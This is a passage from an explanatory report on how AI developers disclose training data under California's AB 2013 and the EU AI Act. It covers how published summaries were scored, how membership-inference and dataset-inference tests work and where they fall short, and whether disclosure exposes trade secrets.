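| Developer | Yes, for generative systems open to the public | Yes | Yes | As controller |
| Company that fine-tunes another's model | Yes, for the data it used | Only after a very large modification | Yes, if the result is its own high-risk system | As controller |
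| Deployer that changes nothing | Not for mere use | Not named | No duty to disclose training data | As controller, for its users' data |

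## What have developers disclosed under these laws?

The job-seeker whose CV ended up in a web dataset can now read OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a page of fewer than 300 words that covers all the company's generative systems in California. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, totaling trillions of tokens, without naming a single dataset, partner or website. The opt-out for users' content doesn't help her if she has never used ChatGPT. She can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, but the page offers no way to have her CV removed from the training data.

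### The California statements

Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the statute's twelve topics in order. The table compares it with OpenAI's, based on the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users and human trainers, synthetic data; no word on how it collects the public data | Much the same categories; a general-purpose crawler collects the public data |
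| Copyrighted material | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain | Some data may be subject to other people's rights, in line with "standard industry practice" |
| Personal information | Some data may include it; OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount | Web data includes it "incidentally"; Anthropic uses tools to obscure sensitive data and trains its models to reveal less |

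The statute requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material and personal information. Both companies say only that their datasets may include them, so a reader learns nothing she could not have guessed.

*Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, an article by Johnston in the newsletter Model Republic, goes through Anthropic's statement topic by topic. The title refers to a detector that classified the statement as wholly AI-written. On aggregate consumer information, Anthropic states that its data may include some to the extent that web content or acquired datasets contain it, which is true whatever those sources contain. For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to the system card, the technical report that accompanies each model. Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest model. Johnston also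 could not find the dates when Anthropic first used its datasets, which the statute requires too.

In the companies' defence, the statute requires only a "high-level summary", and Goodwin notes that no official guidance explains how much detail that means. This may excuse a developer from naming its datasets, but it hardly excuses leaving out a date. It also doesn't explain Anthropic's figure for size, "billions of tokens", which Johnston thought too low by a factor of at least ten thousand, judging by what other companies had used. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the European document for the later model Claude Opus 5, the company ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens. Ten trillion is technically ten thousand billion, but few readers would take "billions" to mean that much.

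Johnston also found that Anthropic's statement does not mention its programme of buying and scanning printed books, or the pirated book collections revealed in litigation over its training data. Anthropic agreed to settle that litigation for $1.5 billion. Johnston still rates the statement as perhaps the best of its kind, and describes those of OpenAI and xAI as similarly vague. By mid-January 2026, Goodwin had seen only OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, and expected other developers to model their own on these two. If they do, the two companies will have settled what "high-level" means without any court or regulator having considered it.

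### Five documents in January

Five months after Europe began requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for examples in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They used search engines and chatbots, and read model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with six large providers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found no summary from any of them. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. A month earlier, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had reported only very brief descriptions of training data in those two companies' model cards.

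Blankvoort and colleagues found four labelled summaries from smaller developers, for the models SmolLM3 (Hugging Face), Apertus (the Swiss AI Initiative), Bielik (the open collaboration SpeakLeash) and Bria 3.2 (Bria AI). They also found a file called "Data Summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4. They were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as the legal document, but they assessed it because its structure resembled the official template.

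To grade the five, they broke the template into 242 small questions, which they call metrics. Each belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a score for transparency, and accessibility and comprehension make up a score for usefulness. An evaluator gives each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies this by a weight for the question's importance. The weights run from 1 to 25, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*. (The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, is where Blankvoort and Pandit work.)

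Take four of the questions about completeness. Has the developer given its name (weight 5), its contact details (5), the types of data it trained on (3) and the date it released the model in the EU (1)? Suppose a developer gives its name and the types of data, only part of its contact details, and no date. It earns:

(1 × 5) + (0.5 × 5) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 1) = 10.5 points

It could have earned at most 14 points, so it scores 75%. If it had given the date but left out its name, it would have earned 6.5 points, or 46%.

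The lab says it calculates the overall score by adding up all the points and dividing by the maximum possible, so a section of the template with many heavily weighted questions counts for more. Blankvoort and colleagues instead describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, which doesn't quite match the published totals. For example, Apertus's eight section scores for transparency average 95.2%, but its overall score is 92.9%.

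| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Some of the lost points reflect real gaps. SpeakLeash sent readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the law on personal information. Other deductions concern how the form was filled in. Hugging Face left out one field on synthetic data and put the information in the next field, and that section scored 60% for transparency and zero for usefulness.

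Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four teams with labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote their paper. It accepted the criticisms and said it would act on them in its next summary. The researchers, who work in a university laboratory, couldn't require any team to take part, and Apertus had the least to fear from doing so because it had the highest score.

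### Good marks for a form

These scores rate how developers filled in a form and don't show whether the entries are true. The evaluators assume that an entry is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, and an entry that states almost nothing is hard to contradict. In a later assessment, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's section on private datasets scored 0% for clarity, 27% for completeness and 100% for correctness.

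A developer also loses no points on questions that don't apply to it. This is fair, but it gives a company that scraped the open web on a large scale many more chances to lose points than one with little to declare, even if both are equally candid. Bria AI states that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little, and it scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. Apertus and SmolLM3 scored 100% in the section on scraped data, where four of the six qualities did not apply to them. All six applied to Bielik, which scored 84% for transparency and 51% for usefulness in the same section.

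The lab acknowledges that the weights are a matter of judgement. It also counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer information, so a low score does not prove a breach. One evaluator scored each summary and the other checked the result. They had no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than if both had scored the summaries separately.

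Even so, the Phi-4 document does badly. It scored nearly 60 points below Apertus, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of scoring weights. The ranking of the other four doesn't mean much. The more useful result is that Apertus, a public research project, filled in the form well, which makes it hard for much richer companies to claim that they can't.

### From none to eighty

The large providers published their summaries some months later. In March 2026 there was still nothing to assess from OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). OpenAI last updated its summary for GPT-5.5 on 26 June, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026). Google dated the first version of its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro models 2 July, at least seven months after it released Gemini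 3 Pro in the EU. Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 23 July, the day it released the model. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to impose fines.

The duty to publish hadn't changed in that time, but the prospect of a penalty had, and this probably prompted the companies to publish. They may also have needed a year to prepare the documents. They have kept publishing since. OpenAI completed its summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, the day before it released the model.

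The AI Accountability Lab keeps a public list of the summaries it finds. *Discovered Public Summaries* listed 44 in August, and *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December. All six providers that had none in January now have at least one. Anthropic has added summaries for models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 since August. ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent, Nvidia and Midjourney are on the December list but not the August one. The list shows when the lab found a document, which may be some time after the company published it.

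The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary and don't have one. Google made 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, but the lab could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and the count depends partly on whether one summary can cover a family of models. Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among other models, but the lab still lists Flash-Lite as missing one. OpenAI has declared that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it must still update the summary when the data changes.

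The grades have not risen with the numbers. None of the six large providers has a summary graded above C+ for transparency (60 to 74%) or C for usefulness (50 to 59%). The highest grades went to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. These developers may be more willing to be open, but they may also risk less by it, with fewer rivals studying their methods and fewer rights holders likely to sue.

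### What the large providers wrote

The European form requires more information than the Californian statute, so developers' answers are longer. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.

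| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | No names; "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Most relevant domains scraped | Categories, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | The same four sectors | Categories, such as mathematics sites, and "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" |
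| Refusals by rights holders | Its crawler respects robots.txt; it uses a US government list of piracy sites when filtering | Its common crawlers obey robots.txt; publishers can refuse AI training separately | Its crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate" |
| Users' data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats with Gemini, among other products | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it or sends feedback; staff use of internal models |
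| Models behind the synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed others | Types of model only |
| Other sources | Data that vendors and "experienced professionals" create | Data from its business operations and workforce | "Acquired physical texts" |

The clearest failure is that none of the three gives the list of top domains that the template requires, or names any website. OpenAI says it scraped "general-interest sites", which doesn't tell a newspaper whether it was one of them. Anthropic refers to .com, .org and .net, which cover a large part of the web.

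Still, these forms contain information that the California statements don't. The job-seeker now knows that OpenAI and Anthropic both trained on Common Crawl. Because Common Crawl publishes its archives, she could look for her page there, though she couldn't tell whether it survived the companies' filters. Anthropic's "acquired physical texts" probably refers to the scanned books that Johnston found missing from its California statement. The template has a box for sources that fit nowhere else, which is harder to pass over than a general request for "sources". The entry still omits how many books there were and whose they were.

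Fixed questions also give a forum specific answers to follow up. OpenAI says it crawled the web from about March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded in 2015, and in California it dates its first collection of data to about 2018. Perhaps 2013 is the date of the oldest pages in an archive that somebody else made, but that wouldn't answer the question of when OpenAI crawled the web. Anthropic marks audio and video as not applicable to Claude Opus 5, yet lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data, which suggests that it trained on transcripts of recordings. For the question of whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other", a box that Google's copy of the form doesn't have, instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote about "broad partnerships".

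Google's answers are the least informative. For the collection period, it gives the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, but no start date. Its summary for Gemma 4 is nearly identical to the one for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4*. Either the two models were trained on much the same data or the summaries are too general to show the differences.

The summaries' disclosures about personal information mostly concern users. The template has no question about people who merely appear in the data, and almost the only information about them in these three documents is OpenAI's remark that it filters the data to reduce personal information. The summaries cover copyright a little better because of the questions on licences and refusals. But on the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still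 missing* reported that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training, which are the sources of most interest to rights holders and the ones a company's lawyers would be most reluctant to disclose.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving its new powers, the AI Office used them to send providers a "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, according to the compliance news service GRIP. Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers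 of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, which concern safety and security more than training data. Mätzler founded a firm that represents such providers in Europe, which explains Mätzler's inside knowledge and may explain the attention to appointing a representative.

With these requests, a forum questioned the summaries for the first time, which is the second phase of accountability. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. In early December the lab still described fines as a future risk. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower tool may matter most for the accuracy of the summaries, since an employee who knows what went into a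 dataset can contradict an entry that looks correct to outsiders.

In California, the record is much thinner. Goodwin wrote in January that it remained to be seen how the state would enforce AB 2013. Some months later, Johnston argued that Anthropic's statement falls short of the statute's minimum, but left the matter to "courts and regulators". Neither mentions any action by the state against a developer, although neither would have known about an inquiry that the attorney general had not announced. They do discuss xAI's lawsuit against the attorney general.

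## How much detail does each purpose need, and can it be checked?

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained its image generator on a drawing she put on her website. She can learn from a European public summary that the company scraped pictures from the web, and perhaps that it used Common Crawl. Even a summary ten times as long probably wouldn't mention her drawing, because it would still describe kinds of data rather than individual works.

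Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure, according to what the developer hands over:

1. a description of the dataset, such as its size, its kinds of source and how the developer cleaned it
2. a description of the supply chain, including who collected the data, under what licences or consent, and who labelled it on what terms
3. answers to membership queries, the kind of check that California's AB 412 proposed
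4. a sample of the data
5. access to all of it

Each level reveals more of the data than the one before, but readers can't always use it to answer the same questions. Hong and colleagues needed only a random 0.1% sample of CommonPool to estimate how much personal information the dataset contained. If the heron were in CommonPool, a sample of that size would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Someone with full access could find the heron, but could not tell from the files what the labellers earned or whether the illustrator had agreed to anything.

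### Five purposes

The table gives the least disclosure that would serve each of five purposes, mostly following Shen and colleagues, and compares it with current law.

| Purpose | Least disclosure needed | What the law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: is my data in there? | Membership query | California: whether the data includes personal information. EU: notice, often on a web page, and a right to ask | An answer from developers who can't find the person in their data |
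| Copyright: did they use my work? | Membership query, plus the source of the copy | California: whether the data includes protected works. EU: the top domains scraped | Any answer about a single work |
| Representativeness: whom does the data cover? | Random sample or full access | EU: authorities can obtain the data behind high-risk systems, once those rules apply | Anything an outsider could measure |
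| Leaked test questions | Description of the filtering; a membership query for a particular test | No specific rule | Both |
| Labour conditions | Description of the supply chain | No rule about labellers' pay or treatment | All of it |

Someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a general description of the dataset, though this will rarely give her much choice, since nearly every model trained on the open web has personal data in its training set. Someone who wants to know whether a dataset includes her own data needs a membership query, which checks for specific records. Shen and colleagues find no current policy that requires developers to answer one, but this is slightly too strong for Europe, where Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a controller whether it is processing data about her. Article 11 exempts a controller that can show it is unable to identify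 her, unless she provides information that lets it do so, such as the CV she is worried about.

A query tool open to everyone would also create a privacy problem. An employer could submit an applicant's photograph and ask whether it was in a dataset of psychiatric patients. Developers would have to check who was asking, as AB 412 would have required.

In a copyright dispute, confirming that a work is in the training data may not settle much. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), as Kochetkov recounts, an American court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. A novelist who learned that her book was in the data would still need to know where the company got its copy. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to link any work to its source.

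Representativeness is a matter of proportions, which can be estimated from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 portraits would show what share of a dataset's portraits are of people over 65, to within about three percentage points, provided that someone other than the developer draws the sample. However, Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give extra weight to examples from a minority during training. A forum that cares about how a model treats older people should therefore also test the model.

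Leaked test questions distort a model's score in the same way as images that appear in both ImageNet's training and validation sets. The closest legal rule is the AI Act's requirement that data for high-risk systems be as free of errors as possible, but a leaked question is arguably not an error. A developer can describe how it filtered out test questions, and the test's maker could then ask whether a few specific questions are still in the training data. Sending the developer the whole test would risk leaking more of it.

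Only the supply chain description can cover labour conditions, and a company could write it without revealing any training data. Of the five gaps, this seems the easiest to close.

### What counts as being in the data?

Suppose the company agrees to search for the heron, compares her file with its own files, and answers no. That answer could be true of her exact file even if the model had trained on altered copies of the drawing. A publisher had put a cropped version on its website, fans had reposted the drawing with a colour filter, and a shop had traced it for a mug.

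Text has the same problem. Developers usually treat a passage as part of a dataset if the two share a run of words or tokens of a certain length. Stock phrases produce many false matches if the required run is short, while a few edits can hide a copy if it is long. A translation may share no words with the original.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that this definition can fit a model's behaviour badly. They trained language models and looked for 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which could still finish about 40% of them. Some passages had survived as near-copies or in fragments, and others were easy to predict, such as a sequence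 of numbers. When the researchers also deleted looser matches, the figure fell to about 1%. They also built training data that taught a model to reproduce six chosen texts, even though the data contained no long run of words from them. A developer could do the same and, by this definition, truthfully deny that a text was in its data.

Near-copies can also mislead someone testing whether a model trained on a particular text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used news articles that many websites had republished with small changes. They set a standard statistical test to raise a false alarm for 1% of articles that a model had not trained on. When the model had trained on a near-copy of an article but not the article itself, the false alarm rate was 99.7%. Removing the closest copies and retraining hardly helped. Paraphrased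 copies had much less effect, producing false alarms for 10% of articles when the test was set to allow 5%. So this kind of test mostly detects wording, and a positive result shows that the model trained on some version of the text.

If the illustrator wants to know whether the company copied her work, the cropped heron should count, but if she wants to know whether its crawler ignored her website's robots.txt file, only the copy from that site counts. A check for leaked test questions should count translations too, because a model could learn the answer from one. No single definition suits all of these purposes, so a developer that answers a membership query should also state what it searched for and how close a match had to be.

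### Searching the data itself

The illustrator can't confirm the company's answer unless somebody else can look at the data. In the United States, this usually takes a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the court allowed the book authors who sued to inspect training data. Inspection is the most direct check available because it doesn't depend on how much the model has memorized. But Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training may search only for matching strings of text, which would miss paraphrases and translations. The inspector also sees only the data the company has kept and handed over.

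Company records can be more useful than the data or the model. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the *Bartz* ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. An invoice or a download log can show where a book came from, which a search of the training files is unlikely to reveal. The illustrator could see such records only if she could afford to sue, and she would have to sue without knowing whether the company had used her drawing.

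A regulator could check the data for her, so that she would not have to sue. The AI Act gives authorities access to the datasets of high-risk systems, but an ordinary image generator is not one. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can request documentation and evaluate the model. Its first requests are very recent, so there is little evidence yet of how well it can compare a summary with the data behind it, or whether it has the staff to do so.

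Anyone can search data that a developer has published. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that were not in the training data of the open language model OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI had released that data, so the researchers could search all 8.3 tebibytes for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in their documents. They found and removed 156 documents that they would otherwise have treated as new. The search could have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps, but few companies let outsiders run even this kind of search.

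The illustrator can look for her web address in CommonPool's published table, but finding it there wouldn't tell her whether this company had downloaded the drawing.

### Testing the model

If nobody can inspect the data, the remaining option is to look for traces of it in the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities are usually slightly higher for text it was trained on than for other text. But text made of common phrases gets a high probability even if the model wasn't trained on it, so the stronger membership tests, which check whether a text was in the training data, compare the model with "reference" models trained without that text.

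Such a test can easily mislead when the company didn't use most of the works tested. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 drawings by its members, including the heron, and the company had used 200 of them. The test correctly flags 60% of the used drawings and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 196 | 316 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,604 | 9,684 |
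| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 316 flagged drawings, or 38%, were in the training data, so if the test flags the heron, the company probably didn't use it. The test is fairly accurate, but its wrong flags (2% of the 9,800 unused drawings) outnumber its correct ones (60% of the 200 used). If the company had used 5,000 of the drawings, the same test would flag 3,000 correctly and 100 wrongly, and 97% of its flags would be correct. The agency therefore needs a rough idea of how many drawings the company used to interpret the result, but that is usually what it is trying to find out.

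Real tests are much weaker than this invented one. A common measure is how often a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item from the training data than to a randomly chosen item from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known tests. When models saw each text once, as is usual in large training runs, the test stayed below 70%. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. The result was 69.9% on a model with 85 million parameters and 55.3% on one with about a billion. Repetition made the test more accurate, with the result rising from 62% to 74% when one small model trained twice on half of its data.

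Earlier studies had often reported better results, partly because they compared old texts that could have been in a model's training data with new ones that couldn't. A test can do well on such a comparison just by recognising the newer topics. Banaei and colleagues avoided this by making 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly choosing one of each pair to insert into the last stage of OLMo 2's training. They could also compare their model with the official one, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. An outsider investigating a company would not have such a good reference. Even with this advantage, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had been trained on once, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents.

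They calculated that if half of the suspected documents are in the training data, 79% of the flagged ones are too. That figure falls to 17% if 5% of the suspected documents are in the training data, and to 0.8% if 0.2% are. The test did better on some material. It caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. It also caught about 79% of the scientific papers that they had inserted eight times, although they based this estimate on only about 100 pairs.

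Checking whether a model trained on a particular image is not much easier. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only an image generator's ordinary output. The test rewords a picture's caption in several ways and checks whether the generator keeps producing something close to the original. On early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are known, it caught about 14% to 17% of the training images while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. A positive result therefore roughly triples the odds that the generator trained on an image. If the illustrator had put the chance at one in ten, a positive result should raise her estimate to about one in four.

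Qi and colleagues also report success on closed generators such as DALL-E 3. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside the companies can confirm what those models trained on. The researchers treated images from LAION as training data and photographs released after the start of 2025 as unused. They filtered the two groups to make them look alike, but the test could still be detecting some remaining difference between them.

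### One drawing or a whole portfolio

The illustrator would do better to ask about all her drawings together, because weak evidence from each one can add up to strong evidence about the group. Banaei and colleagues detected training on a collection in 80% of attempts using 13 matched pairs of documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Qi and colleagues' measure rises above 95% for sets of 30 images. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) also found weak evidence for single works of music and other audio, but more promising results for collections.

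These results depend on having the right comparison. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs instead of 13 when the reference was an earlier published version of OLMo 2, which is closer to what an outsider could get. They also found that inserting thousands of scientific papers made the model better at predicting other scientific papers, including ones it had not been trained on. This side effect was larger than the effect of inserting a particular paper. Likewise, a generator trained on many storybook animals might fit all of the illustrator's animals well without having been trained on any of them.

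She therefore needs similar drawings that the company cannot have used. Her unpublished sketches from the same years might work, but she probably published her better work, so the two groups would differ for reasons unrelated to training. Researchers have tried to solve this by generating the comparison items. For text, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports statistically significant results with fewer than 1,000 samples on most of the datasets it tested.

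In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to estimate what share of a collection a developer used. They have an unrelated image generator make a variation of each picture, then compare the model's responses to the variations and the originals. On one model, their estimates were off by an average of about six percentage points and took less than an hour to compute on a single chip. But they tested only models trained on ImageNet, which is very small by current standards, and models trained on it typically see each picture many times. They also left out the case where a developer had used none of the collection, so a separate test would have to establish that it had used any.

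A perfect collection test could show that the company had trained on her portfolio, but not whether the heron drawing was included. A court might accept a positive result as a reason to let her search the data for individual drawings.

### When a model reproduces the work

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that when a model reproduces a long passage word for word, this can still be good evidence that it trained on that passage, if someone first measures how often the model reproduces comparable text that it cannot have seen. Most people would draw that conclusion from the reproduction alone, but the experiment in which new models completed deleted passages seems to undermine this inference.

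For example, they gave the largest version of OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages from entries written later. About a quarter of the exact matches on training passages could therefore have been predictable text. They set a threshold from the unseen passages and count only results above it. Their definition of training data includes near-copies, so a result above the threshold shows that the model trained on the text in some form but doesn't identify the exact source.

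Longer passages allow much stronger conclusions. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold for detecting memorisation of a 50-token passage could be as low as a probability of 10⁻²⁷. A model can therefore show clear signs of having memorised a passage that nobody would ever get it to print. Investigators need the model's probabilities to see these signs, but many commercial services don't provide them. A lack of such signs doesn't show that a passage was absent from the training data, because models forget or never memorise most of what they train on.

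### Marked data and cryptographic commitments

Owners can make their work easier to detect by marking it before anyone collects it. Suppose the illustrator invents 1,000 nonsense captions, chooses one at random, publishes it with all her new drawings, and keeps the other 999 private. If a model later gives the published caption the highest probability of the 1,000, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening without training on it. The private captions give her the well-matched comparison that she lacked for her drawings.

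She is too late to do this for the original heron, but she could mark new copies. A developer might also remove strange captions when cleaning its data, and a caption that appears only once might leave too faint a trace. She could instead hide a pattern in the picture, which is harder to notice but might not survive resizing. Shen and colleagues think marks could be indisputable evidence, but they list the marks' survival through data cleaning and later changes to the model as an open research problem.

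A cryptographic check would put the burden on the developer, which could compute a short digital fingerprint of its whole dataset before training and deposit it with a regulator. Changing one pixel in one image would change the fingerprint. If a court later ordered the company to produce the dataset, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it was the same one. This much uses ordinary technology, and the public can't learn anything about the data from the fingerprint.

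The fingerprint does not show that the company trained on that dataset and nothing else. To show that, the company would need to supply a mathematical proof that every training step used only the deposited data, or train inside secure hardware that certifies what it has processed. Shen and colleagues treat both as research directions, and part of the work is making them efficient enough for large models. The methods also depend on exact matches, so a fingerprint of the illustrator's original file would not match that of a resized copy.

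### Checking for omissions

Suppose the company states that it trained on 40 named collections. To check whether it used them, a forum can take a few hundred items from each and use the collection tests to see whether the model seems to have trained on them. This is becoming practical, given open access to the model and good comparison data.

Checking that the company left nothing out is much harder. The forum would have to test for a forty-first collection without knowing what it was. If someone suspects a particular source, such as a pirated library, they can test the model on books from it. But nobody can test for every website, archive and private purchase that might be missing from the list, and a negative result for any of them would be weak evidence. Omissions are also a problem for membership queries, since a developer can search an incomplete copy of its data and truthfully report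 that the heron isn't in it.

Omissions therefore tend to come to light through whistleblowers or paperwork, as Anthropic's pirated books did in litigation.

A regulator with access to the training logs could make a cruder check by comparing quantities. If a developer declared two trillion tokens of text and the logs showed that the model had processed 14 trillion, either the model had gone through the declared data seven times on average or it had trained on other data. The regulator could ask the developer which, and check the answer against the records of how often each source was repeated.

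## Does disclosure give away trade secrets?

Developers usually justify keeping training logs and data from outsiders by saying that a rival who learned how they chose their data could copy the choice. In December 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, made this argument in a lawsuit to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it.

### Which facts about a dataset could be secret

Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. American federal law and European law use much the same test. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not a rival who works it out independently. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret, so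 a selection of web pages might be one even though anyone can read the pages.

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, it limits their access by role and by time, and it stages mock break-ins. That probably satisfies the requirement to try. Whether secrecy makes the information valuable depends on the fact in question.

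| Fact | Why it might be a valuable secret | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A rival could acquire the ones it lacks | Many are obvious, and rivals already use them |
| Mixture | Good proportions take costly experiments to find | They may not suit a different model |
| Filtering | It shows which data the developer thinks works best | Much of it, such as removing duplicates, is routine |
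| Size | A rival could see how far behind it is | A total reveals little about the contents |
| Suppliers | A rival could approach the same seller | Developers announce some of these deals themselves |

The proportions in which a developer mixes its data sources seem the strongest candidate for a trade secret. A developer that draws on five sources and considers proportions in steps of 5% has 10,626 possible mixtures to choose from. Nobody would train a model on each, but narrowing them down takes experiments, which a rival could skip if it knew the chosen proportions. Knowing only the names of the five sources would save the rival much less work. The European template doesn't ask for the proportions, and AB 2013 lets developers give sizes in general ranges.

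### The secrecy argument

The trade-secret argument against disclosure has three premises: the choice of data gives a developer a competitive advantage, a public summary reveals that choice, and the developer's loss outweighs the gain to oversight.

xAI supports its claim about advantage with the example of a model trained on legal texts. Many developers would use the courts' own websites, but some might think of Justia, a free legal website, or assemble a private collection of lawyers' briefs. Justia is a poor example, since any competent team collecting American law would come across it. The briefs are a better one, but a rival who heard about them would still have to get hold of some. Similarly, litigation made Anthropic's programme of scanning printed books public, but an imitator would still need to buy and scan millions of them. Learning about a source helps a rival most when the source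 is hard to think of and cheap to obtain, and there may not be many such sources.

Some developers publish their full training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for OLMo 2, and Hugging Face published the data mixture for SmolLM3. Both have continued to release models. But the Allen Institute is a non-profit and Hugging Face makes its money from its platform, so neither had much to lose. No company that depends on selling a leading closed model has done the same, so we can only guess how much such a company would lose.

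Whether a summary reveals the choice of data depends on how detailed it is. OpenAI names no dataset at all on its Californian page. xAI posted its own document on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and told the court that the document does not reveal its trade secrets. If the document satisfies the statute, xAI has by its own account complied without losing any secrets. It fears that California will ask for more. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. This is plausible for an entry such as "licensed radiology reports", but not for "publicly available internet data".

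The claim that disclosure gives away trade secrets is much stronger for Europe's list of top domains. A rival could feed a ranked list of 50,000 websites straight into its crawler. This may be why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left the list out, although fear of lawsuits from the websites' owners would explain the omission equally well.

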